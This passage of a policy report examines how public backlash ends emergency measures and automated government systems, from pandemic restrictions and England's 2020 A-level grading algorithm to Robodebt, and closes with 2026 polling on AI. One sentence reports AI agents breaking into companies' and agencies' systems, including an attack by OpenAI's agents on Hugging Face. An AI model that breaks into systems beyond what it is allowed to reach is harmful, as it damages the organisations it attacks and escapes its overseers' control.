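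| Wish for a strong leader | −3.7 | −1.4 (not significant) |

The panel figures are better evidence of cause and effect. A person who has always distrusted politicians may also find their rules unbearable, which would inflate the first column but not the second, because a lifelong attitude doesn't change between two interviews. The method also removes the effects of changes that everyone experienced in the same survey round, but it can't rule out the effects of other changes in one person's life at the same time, such as losing a job. About half of the panel was Danish, and most members took part only twice.

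These effects are too small to turn national opinion against the government's policy. If average fatigue rose by 9.1 points, as in the example, the panel estimate implies that average opposition would rise by about one point, which few national polls would detect. Opposition rose much more among people whose own fatigue rose steeply, and they were more likely to join a protest.

### How far the thermostat explains it

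Two of the three influences on fatigue fit the thermostatic model. Stricter rules raise P, the policy people already have, and so reduce the demand for more. Deaths raise P\*, the amount of policy people want, and so make the same rules easier to bear. In line with this, *Changes in Public Response Associated With Various COVID-19 Restrictions in Ontario, Canada*, a study of Twitter posts, found that people were more accepting of extra days of business closure when cases were high.

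The effect of time fits less well, because the model has no term for people growing tired of an unchanged policy. One could add fatigue as a slow fall in P\*, on the reasoning that a tenth week without visitors is harder to bear than the first. But fatigue can also recede. In Denmark and Germany it rose from October 2020 to March 2021 and had fallen by September, according to *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*. In Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States*, Michael Bang Petersen, one of Jørgensen's co-authors, therefore suggests that governments tighten and loosen restrictions as needed instead of holding them constant.

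*The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity*, a study of four Western democracies, reports that people whose burden grew became less satisfied with their political system and more open to misinformation, but did not turn against their fellow citizens. Because the discontent spread beyond the restrictions that caused it, a government could lift all of them and still face anger.

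### Did majorities want the measures to end?

In April 2020, when support was at its height, 12% of Americans said the limits where they lived went too far, 26% said they did not go far enough and 61% said they were about right, the Canadian radio station CKOM reported. According to *The limitations of polling data in understanding public support*, British support for lockdown policies had weakened by December 2020, but people still favoured all of them except limits on hospital visitors.

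Governments then lifted restrictions before most people asked them to. England ended its last ones on 19 July 2021. McDonnell and Smith (2021) found in *English people want to bring back mask wearing and social distancing* that 46% thought this was too soon, 33% thought the timing was right and 12% thought it was too late. As restrictions eased in the United States early in 2022, 58% of Americans said that controlling the virus mattered more than lifting restrictions, and 38% said the opposite, according to ABC News' *Even as pandemic restrictions ease, 6 in 10 prioritize COVID-19 controls*.

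Most people in England did not want the strictest restrictions back, however. When the Omicron variant arrived there in late 2021, 68% opposed closing pubs and restaurants again and 64% opposed another stay-at-home order, according to YouGov's *Most English adults are opposed to a return to strict lockdown rules*. That opposition would have made these rules hard to bring back, but the polls do not show that a majority had forced governments to end them.

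### Laws and declarations that expired

Parliament passed Britain's Coronavirus Act on 25 March 2020 and set its temporary powers to expire after two years. According to the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, some MPs wanted the powers to end sooner, so the government offered them a vote every six months. The Commons voted to keep the powers in September 2020 and March 2021.

The UK Government (2022) reported that it had ended 20 of the Act's temporary provisions early. Most of the others expired on schedule at the end of 24 March 2022. Ministers kept five, which dealt with inquests, courts and sick pay. The regulations extending these five took effect on 24 March, before either House had approved them, and the Lords did not approve them until 25 April. In an earlier report, the UK Government (2022) noted that the Act also contains permanent provisions, which Parliament can remove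 only by passing a new law.

The expiry of the Coronavirus Act also left England with the power to impose another lockdown. Scottish ministers had only temporary lockdown powers, and in 2022 they asked for lasting ones. The Scottish Government's *Coronavirus (Recovery and Reform) Act 2022*, a reply to a member of the public who had asked for the justification, says that England and Wales had held similar powers for over a decade.

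The *Coronavirus (Recovery and Reform) (Scotland) Bill* passed by 66 votes to 52, although the Scottish opposition called it a "power grab", according to Inverclyde Chamber, a local business association. The new powers apply to any future public health emergency, according to the Scottish Parliament. Scotland therefore has permanent powers to take measures that it first took only under temporary law.

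The American federal emergency declarations could be renewed indefinitely. A public health emergency lasts 90 days unless the health secretary renews it, and successive secretaries kept this one in force for more than three years, until it lapsed on 11 May 2023. Congress ended the separate national emergency a month earlier, with a resolution that President Biden signed on 10 April. The 90-day limit did little to shorten the public health emergency because one official could extend it without a vote. Most powers in the UK's Coronavirus Act, which needed action by Parliament to continue, ended a year sooner.

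### A rule that the Supreme Court blocked

The courts stopped another federal measure much sooner. In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, issued a rule requiring workers at employers with at least 100 staff to be vaccinated or to wear masks and take a weekly test. The National Federation of Independent Business, a trade association, challenged the rule along with other business groups and many states. The Supreme Court blocked the rule by six votes to three in *NFIB v. OSHA* on 13 January 2022, ten weeks after OSHA issued it.

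The majority reasoned that Congress had authorised OSHA to deal with dangers at work, not with public health in general. On the same day the court let the government require vaccination for staff in health facilities that take federal money. The decisions differed because the statutes allowed different things, and neither is evidence of what the public wanted. Public resistance mattered because organised opponents had the money and lawyers to sue within days.

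### State laws that overshot

Legislators in several American states ended pandemic orders and also took away powers that officials had held before 2020, much as a thermostat that reacts late can overshoot its target.

State legislators introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health authority between January 2021 and 20 May 2022, and enacted 191 of them (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2023). Of these, 65 laws in 25 states limited emergency authority, and 17 laws in 12 states strengthened public health.

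According to a narrower count by the Center for Public Health Law Research (2022), 21 states had laws in effect by 20 May 2022 that limited their executive's power to issue public health emergency orders. In 14 of them, legislators had limited the governor, state agencies and local officials alike. Utah set a time limit on emergency orders, North Dakota required elected officials to approve a health officer's actions, and Tennessee stopped the governor and health officials from requiring COVID-19 vaccination. *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022) lists other laws that forbid officials to require masks or close businesses.

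Only some of this is overshoot. Under a law like North Dakota's, the government can still act, but someone voters can remove from office has to agree. A review by the health news service KHN, carried by Medical Xpress (2021), found that some legislatures had given such powers to themselves or to local politicians. A ban like Tennessee's is a clearer case of overshoot because it removes an option no matter who is in charge.

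The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) warns that many of these laws will weaken both the response to future emergencies and everyday public health work. The timing of the laws supports this warning, although the Network has long supported health officials and could be expected to object. Many state legislatures sit only in the first months of the year, so legislators were reacting to an earlier wave than the one in which their laws first applied. KHN found that much of the legislation was taking effect in September 2021, when hospital admissions in some areas were approaching or passing their pandemic peaks.

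The 65 laws do not show what most Americans wanted. Republicans controlled the legislatures of Utah, North Dakota, Tennessee and Kansas, the first state to pass such a law in 2021. Opposition to pandemic rules had become partisan, and a party that controls a state can pass laws that most of the country opposes. The laws may also outlast the mood that produced them, as the ban on seat-belt interlocks did.

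### China's retreat from zero-COVID

From early 2020 China's government tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, a policy known as zero-COVID. On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, a city under long lockdown, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed lockdown barriers had trapped residents and blocked firefighters, which officials denied. Crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities over the following days, some holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government let people with mild infections isolate at home and ended most routine testing. A month later it stopped quarantining travellers from abroad.

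The protests may have affected the month in which China's policy ended more than whether it ended. The government had begun to relax some rules on 11 November, before the fire, and outbreaks were spreading faster than local officials could contain them. Testing and quarantine were also draining local budgets. *Evaluating public opinions*, a study of Chinese reactions to pandemic policy, reports that the public first wanted strict measures and later wanted them eased. It links this shift to Omicron, which spread more easily but was less deadly. Repeated lockdowns and mass testing probably added to people's fatigue, as *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* suggests.

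The case does show that a government without competitive elections can reverse a major policy when people resist it openly. But the reversal came only after nearly three years, and so suddenly that hospitals had little time to prepare for a huge winter wave. Protest has ended narrower pandemic measures much faster, such as England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm, which ministers dropped within days.

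### Why telehealth outlived the child tax credit

Some pandemic measures gave people benefits instead of restricting them. In March 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit for one year from $2,000 a child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six. The government paid part of it in monthly instalments from July to December, which reached tens of millions of families. An extension needed the vote of every Democratic senator, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to support it.

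No mass movement demanded an end to the monthly child tax credit payments, and parents did not organise on a large scale to save them. Child poverty, on the Census Bureau's broader measure, rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022. Six months of payments may have been too short a time for parents to organise or to think of the money as theirs, which could explain why loss aversion did not make the benefit hard to withdraw. The 2025 tax law set the ordinary credit at $2,200 a child, still the amount for 2026, and did not restore the monthly payments.

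Telehealth (medical appointments by video or telephone) had better-organised supporters. In 2020 the government waived rules that had kept Medicare, the insurance scheme for older Americans, from paying for most of these appointments. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended for Several More Years*, the waivers lift limits on where patients may live and let them take appointments at home. They also let more professionals charge for appointments, including physical therapists and speech-language pathologists.

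Congress has repeatedly extended Medicare's telehealth waivers, often for short periods, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. They lapsed during the government shutdown of 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again on 30 January 2026. Both lapses resulted from a dispute over the federal budget, not a backlash against video appointments. Medical Economics' *What changed in Medicare telehealth under the 2026 spending bill* (2026) reported that President Trump signed another extension on 3 February 2026. The extension covered the gap retroactively and runs to 31 December 2027.

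ASHA (2026), the association of American audiologists and speech-language pathologists, credits its own lobbying for the part of the extension that covers its members. It also welcomed the separation of telehealth from government funding deadlines, which makes another accidental lapse less likely. Telehealth has become an ordinary way to see a doctor, but the waivers are still temporary more than six years after they began, and the American College of Physicians' *Expiration of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities* advises doctors to prepare for them to expire at the end of 2027.

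The payments to parents and the telehealth programme both had sunset clauses, but only the payments ended. Parents had more to lose, but they were scattered, and the payments were expensive for the government. Telehealth had professional associations that could lobby Congress again whenever the deadline approached, and legislators could grant an extension without taking sides in a party dispute.

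### What happened to the surveillance tools

In mid-March 2020, 66% of French respondents opposed using mobile phones to track infected people. Opposition fell to 46% a week later and 38% three weeks after that, according to *The fragility of democratic freedoms in the Covid-19 pandemic*, an article on the political science blog The Loop. Within a month, fear had changed what people would accept. Whether they would later want the tools withdrawn depended partly on whether the tools were still visibly in use.

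Many European contact-tracing apps closed with little trouble. The app for England and Wales, which shut down in April 2023, let phones exchange random codes by Bluetooth and warned users who had been near an infected person. The record of these contacts stayed on the phones, so the police had no central list of who had met whom. The app had no purpose once people stopped reporting infections.

Singapore's TraceTogether system let the authorities retrieve contact data and match it to a named person. The government had told users that it would use the data only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. After public criticism, Parliament limited that access to serious crimes while the system was still running. The government wound the system down in early 2023.

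In March 2020 the Israeli government let the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, trace infected people's contacts with telephone data it already collected to fight terrorism. The Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that this required a law, which the Knesset passed that summer. In March 2021 the court restricted the tracking to people who would not cooperate with contact tracers. The government revived the tracking for a few days when Omicron appeared, then ended it. The underlying system remained, so a later government could use it again without building a new one.

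China's health codes reached furthest into daily life. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and people needed a green one to enter shops, stations and offices. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 bank customers, many of whom had planned to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. The authorities punished five officials after a public outcry. When zero-COVID ended, China shut down its national travel-tracking app and stopped most health-code checks, but some local systems had gained other uses. Shanghai kept its code as a digital pass for city services, including buses and libraries, much as the planners of Britain's identity card had tied it to the ration book.

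## Has backlash removed automated decision systems already in use?

Tracing apps and health codes mostly collected information about people. During the pandemic England also used an automated system to decide students' exam grades, and public anger forced the government to drop it four days after the results came out. This is the closest precedent for reversing a government's decision to delegate to AI in a crisis, although the system was a statistical formula much simpler than current AI.

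### How a formula set A-level grades

A-levels are England's main exams for 18-year-olds, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams. Roger Taylor, chair of the exams regulator Ofqual, told the House of Commons Education Committee that Ofqual had advised holding the exams with students spaced apart or, failing that, delaying them (*Oral evidence*, 2020). The Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, instead told Ofqual to produce calculated grades that followed a similar pattern to earlier years.

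Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous. If Ofqual had used them unchanged, the share of A\* grades, the highest, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

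Taylor told the committee how this can happen even if teachers judge fairly. If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, a teacher can reasonably call every one of them an A student, but in a normal year about 200 would have a bad day and get a B.

Ofqual's model therefore relied on the teachers' rankings and, in most cases, ignored their grades. It worked like this:

1. It took the school's past results in the subject.
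2. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous students had.
3. This gave a predicted share of students for each grade.
4. It handed out the grades in that proportion, starting at the top of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school enters 20 students for chemistry, and the model predicts that 10% will get an A\* and 20% an A. The top two students get an A\* and the next four get an A. If the teachers graded nine students at A or above, those ranked seventh to ninth drop to a B, however good their own work was.

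Small groups needed another rule, because six past students are a poor guide to the next six. Ofqual measured the size of a group, N, with a kind of average of this year's entries and those of past years. In one version that it simulated, the teachers' grades counted fully if N was below 5 and not at all if N was above 15. In between, their weight was:

(15 − N) / 10

When N is 10, the teachers' grades and the model's predictions each count for half. If the teachers gave an A to 40% of the group and the model predicted 20%, the combined figure is 30%. In 2019, 18.5% of A-level entries came from groups with an N of 15 or less. Taylor acknowledged that the small-group rule gave private schools an advantage.

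### Who lost

The model lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades that teachers had submitted and raised 2.2%, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Its figures imply that about 184,000 of the 275,000 students, or two-thirds, had at least one grade lowered. After these changes, 96.4% of grades were within one grade of what the teacher had submitted. But universities usually make offers that depend on particular grades, so a student could lose a place because of a one-grade drop.

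The table shows how often the model lowered teachers' grades at four types of school or college. It also gives the share of entries that received an A or A\* in 2019, under the model, and after the government dropped the model.

| Type | Teachers' grades lowered | A or A\*, 2019 | A or A\*, model | A or A\*, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 33.8% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Comprehensive and middle schools | 41.2% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
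| Sixth-form colleges | 39.8% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Further education colleges | 45.6% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |

Critics said that the model favoured private schools and hurt poorer students. Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, pointed out that the difference between the teachers' grades and the model's at grade C and above was 10.4% for students from lower socio-economic groups and 8.3% for those from higher ones. Taylor replied that private schools had a smaller advantage under the model than under the teachers' grades.

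The table supports both sides. Private schools led comprehensives by 23.8 points in 2019. The model widened that gap to 26.6 points, and returning to the teachers' grades widened it further, to 27.7 points in the final results. But people were comparing the model's grades with the ones their teachers had given them, and by that comparison poorer students had lost more.

The most striking injustices involved very able students at schools with poor past results. Ofqual had known about the problem and, according to committee member David Johnston, thought it affected about 0.2% of young people, which would be around 550 of those taking A-levels. Taylor said that identifying these students required human judgement, so Ofqual had planned to rely on appeals. Their cases gave the press clear examples of the unfair results the formula could produce.

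### Four days in August

Scotland had already abandoned its own model before students in England received their grades on Thursday 13 August. Williamson had responded by promising that students in England could appeal using their mock (practice) exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on Saturday afternoon, but took them down after Williamson called that evening to object. Its board met at about ten o'clock and decided that events were getting out of control.

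Ofqual decided on Sunday evening to return to the teachers' grades and announced this on Monday 17 August. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised for the "real anguish" it had caused. Students kept whichever grade was higher, the teacher's or the model's, so 97.8% of final grades matched the teacher's submission. Taylor later told the committee that the fundamental mistake had been "to believe that this would ever be acceptable to the public".

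The other UK nations used different models, and all of them also went back to grades from schools, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. A flaw specific to Ofqual's formula therefore can't fully explain the reversal.

Several things made the reversal easy. The harm reached every affected student on the same morning, with university places at stake over the next few weeks. These students could compare the grade they had been given with the one their teacher had submitted. Most importantly, the exam boards already held the teachers' grades, so the government had a complete replacement without hiring or training anyone.

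After the reversal, the share of A-level entries graded A or A\* was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, which made the grades less useful to universities and unfair to students in other years. But these universities and students were not protesting that week.

The episode also influenced policy the following year, when exams were cancelled again. In January 2021 Williamson said that "we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would now avoid useful models for fear of another backlash.

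### Robodebt took more than four years

Australia's government began the Robodebt debt recovery scheme as a pilot in 2015 and then expanded it, according to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme was meant to recover benefits that people had wrongly received, and the government hoped it would save billions of dollars.

The scheme relied on income averaging. Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office holds an annual figure. Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, her pay comes to A$500 a fortnight. The system counts that A$500 as unreported income in each fortnight she was on benefits and sends her a bill. She then has to prove that she owes nothing, perhaps with payslips several years old.

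Australia's Robodebt scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The government then said it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time. Before then, people could challenge their own debts, but the government could lose those cases one by one and continue the scheme.

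The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, which is roughly A$2,000 each. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. The New Daily put the settlement at A$1.2 billion, which appears to include debts the government cancelled before collecting them.

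A new government set up a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, in August 2022. The commission reported in July 2023, eight years after the Robodebt scheme began. In a statement titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia accused former ministers of dismissing or ignoring warnings for almost five years. The accusation came from their political opponents, but the commission also heard evidence that officials had ignored serious doubts about whether the scheme was legal.

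Robodebt harmed far more people than the A-level model, but its letters arrived over several years. Someone who received one might think she had made a mistake or that the department knew better. Many recipients were poor or ill and could not afford a lawyer.

The main obstacle to ending the automated demands was that the government would have to give up money it was counting on and admit that it might owe refunds. Staff could still check a claim against payslips, and the government could stop sending the demands whenever it chose.

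### Fraud detection in Michigan and the Netherlands

From 2013, Michigan took a similar approach to unemployment benefits, using its Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud automatically and leaving them to prove their innocence. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that the state kept using MiDAS for two years despite known problems. Some of the people wrongly accused went bankrupt or lost their homes.

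The state stopped the automated accusations in 2015 under pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. In 2017 the legislature required staff to assess fraud by hand, which made this reversal more complete than most. It was possible because the agency could still find people to do the work.

From 2014, the Dutch government used a system called SyRI, which combined data from different sources to flag possible benefit fraud. The government stopped using it in 2020, when a court ruled that the system violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

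In these cases, courts could act for people too few or too poor to threaten a government at an election, but often only after years of harm.

### What 61 cancelled systems have in common

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, searched for automated decision systems that government agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts and searched news reports, official documents and websites, and found 61 systems, more than half of them in North America. Their definition covers any technical system designed to help or replace human decision-making, so many of them are not AI.

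Only 31 of the 61 cases involved a system already in use. In another 12, agencies cancelled the system during development or after a trial, and in the other 18, an authority banned or suspended a technology in advance. About half the cases are therefore evidence on reversing an existing delegation.

The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to each decision, on average more than two per system.

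| Factor | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical reporting in the media | 24 |
| Legal action, including bans passed by city councils | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A critical government review | 12 |
| Intervention by politicians | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
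| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

The most common factor was the agency's doubts about whether the system worked, which could have arisen without public pressure. But the factors often reinforce each other. For example, a journalist may report errors, and the agency may then investigate and find that the system doesn't work.

Of the 19 legal actions, nine were city council ordinances and ten were court cases. Eight of the court cases succeeded, one was still undecided, and in one the agency stopped the system before a court could review it. However, lawyers tend to bring strong cases, and the study would have missed most failed lawsuits because the systems they challenged stayed in use.

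The same problem affects the whole study. It includes only systems that ended, so it can't show what made systems more likely to end. Of the 61 cancelled systems, 24 had bad press. If governments had 1,000 such systems in all and the press criticised 390 of them, about 6% of the criticised systems would have ended and about 6% of the others, so criticism would have made no difference.

Now suppose the press had criticised only 50 of the 1,000 systems. The same 24 cancellations would mean that 48% of the criticised systems were cancelled, compared with 4% of the rest. The study's figures are consistent with both scenarios. We would need a list of the systems that survived to tell which is right, and most governments did not publish one.

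The search method probably also exaggerates the role of public pressure. Researchers who rely on experts and news reports are much more likely to hear of a cancellation that followed a scandal than of a contract that an agency quietly let expire because the software cost too much. Redden and colleagues accept that their list may be incomplete.

Their longer case studies suggest that the A-level model ended unusually quickly. For about two years, Illinois used software to score the risk to children, and for about four, police in the English city of Durham used a tool to assess suspects. Los Angeles police used PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, for about eleven years. They stopped in 2020, after the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition campaigned against it and an official inspector found a range of problems.

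Contracts can also make it harder for governments to withdraw from automated systems. Indiana hired a private company to automate its welfare system, and thousands of people lost food stamps, medical cover or other benefits. The company still expected the state to honour the contract, and the dispute led to a long and expensive court case.

### Banned, then allowed again

Many of the 61 cases involve facial recognition, software that compares a face in a photograph or video with a collection of known faces. Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities that had banned it over concerns about bias and inaccuracy. The cities acted partly because of research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that such systems made far more errors with women and people of colour than with white men.

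New Orleans passed its ban on facial recognition in 2020, after the police admitted hiding their use of it from the city council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy campaign group. Virginia restricted local police use of the technology in 2021, after police in two of its cities had used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, without telling city leaders. Politicians in both places were reacting partly to the secrecy, and they acted soon after learning of it.

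Neither ban lasted long. Virginia replaced its ban in July 2022, a year after it took effect. The New Orleans council, which had passed its ban by six votes to one, voted four to two to loosen it the same month, CPO Magazine reported.

Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) attributes the retreat from bans to crime and lobbying by the technology's developers. Homicide reports in New Orleans had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two, and the police superintendent said his officers needed the technology. The Security Industry Association welcomed the change in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), but it represents the manufacturers.

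In thermostatic terms, the rise in crime may have led the public to want more policing. A new emergency can thus undo an earlier reversal. But council votes are weak evidence of public opinion, and the lobbying may have mattered as much as the crime.

Lifting a ban was also simple in practice. The companies had kept selling the software elsewhere, so the police could start using it again as soon as the law allowed.

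The new rules left police less free to use the software than they had been before the bans. In New Orleans, a superior must approve each request, and police may use the software only to investigate certain serious crimes. The lasting effect of the backlash was therefore regulation rather than removal. Even that regulation may weaken, since EPIC later reported that the city was considering live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, and said it would be the first major American city to specifically allow it.

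### A wartime system that outlasted a protest

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven, which used software to find objects such as vehicles in drone video. The department had far more video than its analysts could watch, and it first used the software in the campaign against Islamic State. Google supplied some of the technology.

More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018, and that June the company said it would not renew its contract. The protest ended Google's involvement, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. Palantir's software became the centre of a wider system for identifying targets and planning operations. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion, and NATO bought a version of the system for its own commanders.

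Project Maven had almost none of the features that made the A-level model easy to remove. Much of its work is secret. The people it helps target live abroad, can't vote in American elections, and can seldom know whether software played any part in what happened to them. Presidents of both parties supported it, so voters had no cue from their party to oppose it. Its strongest opponents worked for a supplier, which the Defense Department could replace. The fighting that first justified the project subsided, but by then the armed forces had found other uses for the system.

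The A-level model and Project Maven were both responses to an emergency, so we can't predict how long a system will last just from knowing that a government adopted it in a crisis. In every removal in the table below, people could still do the work when the system stopped, so we can't learn from these cases what a government would do if backlash came after the necessary staff and skills had gone.

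| System | Adopted in a crisis? | Time to removal | Main trigger | Human fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level model, England | Yes, the pandemic | 4 days after results | Public anger | Teachers' grades, already collected |
| Robodebt, Australia | No, to save money | More than 4 years | Court challenge | Staff could check claims by hand |
| MiDAS fraud decisions, Michigan | No | 2 years | Federal pressure and a lawsuit | Staff took the work back |
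| SyRI, Netherlands | No | 6 years | Court ruling | Investigators could work without it |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | No | About 11 years | Campaign and official review | Officers could plan patrols themselves |
| Police facial recognition, New Orleans | No, but restored during a rise in murders | Several years of hidden use before the 2020 ban, loosened in 2022 | Discovery of the secret use | Ordinary detective work |
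| Project Maven, United States | Yes, the war against Islamic State | Not removed, and still growing in 2025 | Staff protest, which removed only Google | Analysts, but too few for all the video |

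## Is public opinion turning against AI, and are governments responding?

The English students and Australian benefit claimants who fought automated decisions each objected to a particular system that had affected them. By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI in general was developing too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of adults said so, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

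*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the interview dates as 24 to 28 September. By then, news outlets had reported several cases of AI agents breaking into the systems of companies and government agencies, including a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. This timing does not by itself show that the incidents turned the public against AI.

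A single poll can't show that opinion is turning, and earlier polls had similar results. In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in May. In July 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), though the think tank behind that poll favours caution about AI. The polls' questions differ too much to show a trend. Pew, for instance, offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it.

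### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Comparing answers to the same question over time is a better way to look for a turn. Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to the public. The share has hardly changed since, and was again 52% in June 2026.

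The table sets this beside other questions that pollsters have asked more than once.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 52%, 2023 | 52%, June 2026 | 0 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64%, 2024 | 71%, June 2026 | +7 |
| AI will affect the country negatively over the next 10 years (Annenberg) | 42%, spring 2026 | 39%, summer 2026 | −3, not significant |
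| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 49%, spring 2026 | 61%, summer 2026 | +12 |
| Costs of data centres outweigh benefits, Wisconsin (Marquette) | 55%, October 2025 | 78%, August 2026 | +23 |

Data centres are large buildings full of the computers that run AI systems. The two Annenberg rows come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and a similar number between mid-June and mid-July. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the 12-point rise in opposition is unlikely to be due to chance. Opinion on AI in general did not change over the same months.

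Opinion turned against AI in 2023 and against data centres in 2026. The main exception on AI is people under 30, among whom the share more concerned than excited kept rising after 2023, from 42% to 55%. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, with the largest drop among the young.

Some evidence suggests that public opinion is not turning against AI. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that the share of voters worried about AI has fallen over three years to around four in ten, and that slightly more expect AI to be helpful (42%) than harmful (39%). By contrast, 70% called AI a bad thing for society in Marquette University's national poll of April 2026, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Latest Marquette Poll Finds Deep Skepticism of Data Centers and AI* (2026).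 Many people evidently hold mixed views, and their answers depend on how the question is worded.

None of the repeated poll questions was well timed to show whether the summer's incidents changed public opinion. Annenberg had almost finished interviewing when the attack on Hugging Face became public, and the Associated Press poll was taken only once, after that.

### Why the data-centre figures vary so much

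Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports 71% opposition in March 2026, while Annenberg found 49% that month. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and even in its later survey 25% chose that answer. Gallup's figures imply that few people were neutral, and its question was specifically about data centres for AI. A Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found more support (37%) than opposition (28%), although support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to people's energy bills.

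None of these levels is reliable. Gallup's comparison with nuclear power stations is more useful because it used parallel wording for both. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power station in their area, and that opposition has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

Wisconsin has the most detailed series. In the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), the share of registered voters who said the costs of the large data centres planned in the state outweighed the benefits rose from 55% in October 2025 to 70% in February 2026. Its director, Charles Franklin, called this "one of the most sudden changes in public opinion" in the poll's 14 years, according to Marquette Today's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests* (2026). The size of the jump is uncertain because only the October question mentioned that Microsoft had dropped a project after local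 opposition. But the share also rose on a similar question in Marquette's national poll, from 62% in January to 69% in April, as The Center Square's *Poll* reports.

### Did party cues do it?

In October 2025, Wisconsin's parties were indistinguishable on data centres. Franklin linked this to the issue being new and candidates not having campaigned on it yet, according to The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025). The table shows the percentage of each group who said the costs outweighed the benefits in the August poll (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026).

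| Survey | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 53 | 55 | 56 | 55 |
| February 2026 | 55 | 76 | 85 | 70 |
| March 2026 | 62 | 69 | 77 | 69 |
| July 2026 | 67 | 71 | 88 | 76 |
| August 2026 | 64 | 80 | 94 | 78 |

The first jump looks like a response to party cues. While a Republican president was promoting AI, Democrats moved 29 points against data centers and Republicans barely moved. If each party makes up about 45% of registered voters, Democrats account for roughly four-fifths of the shift.

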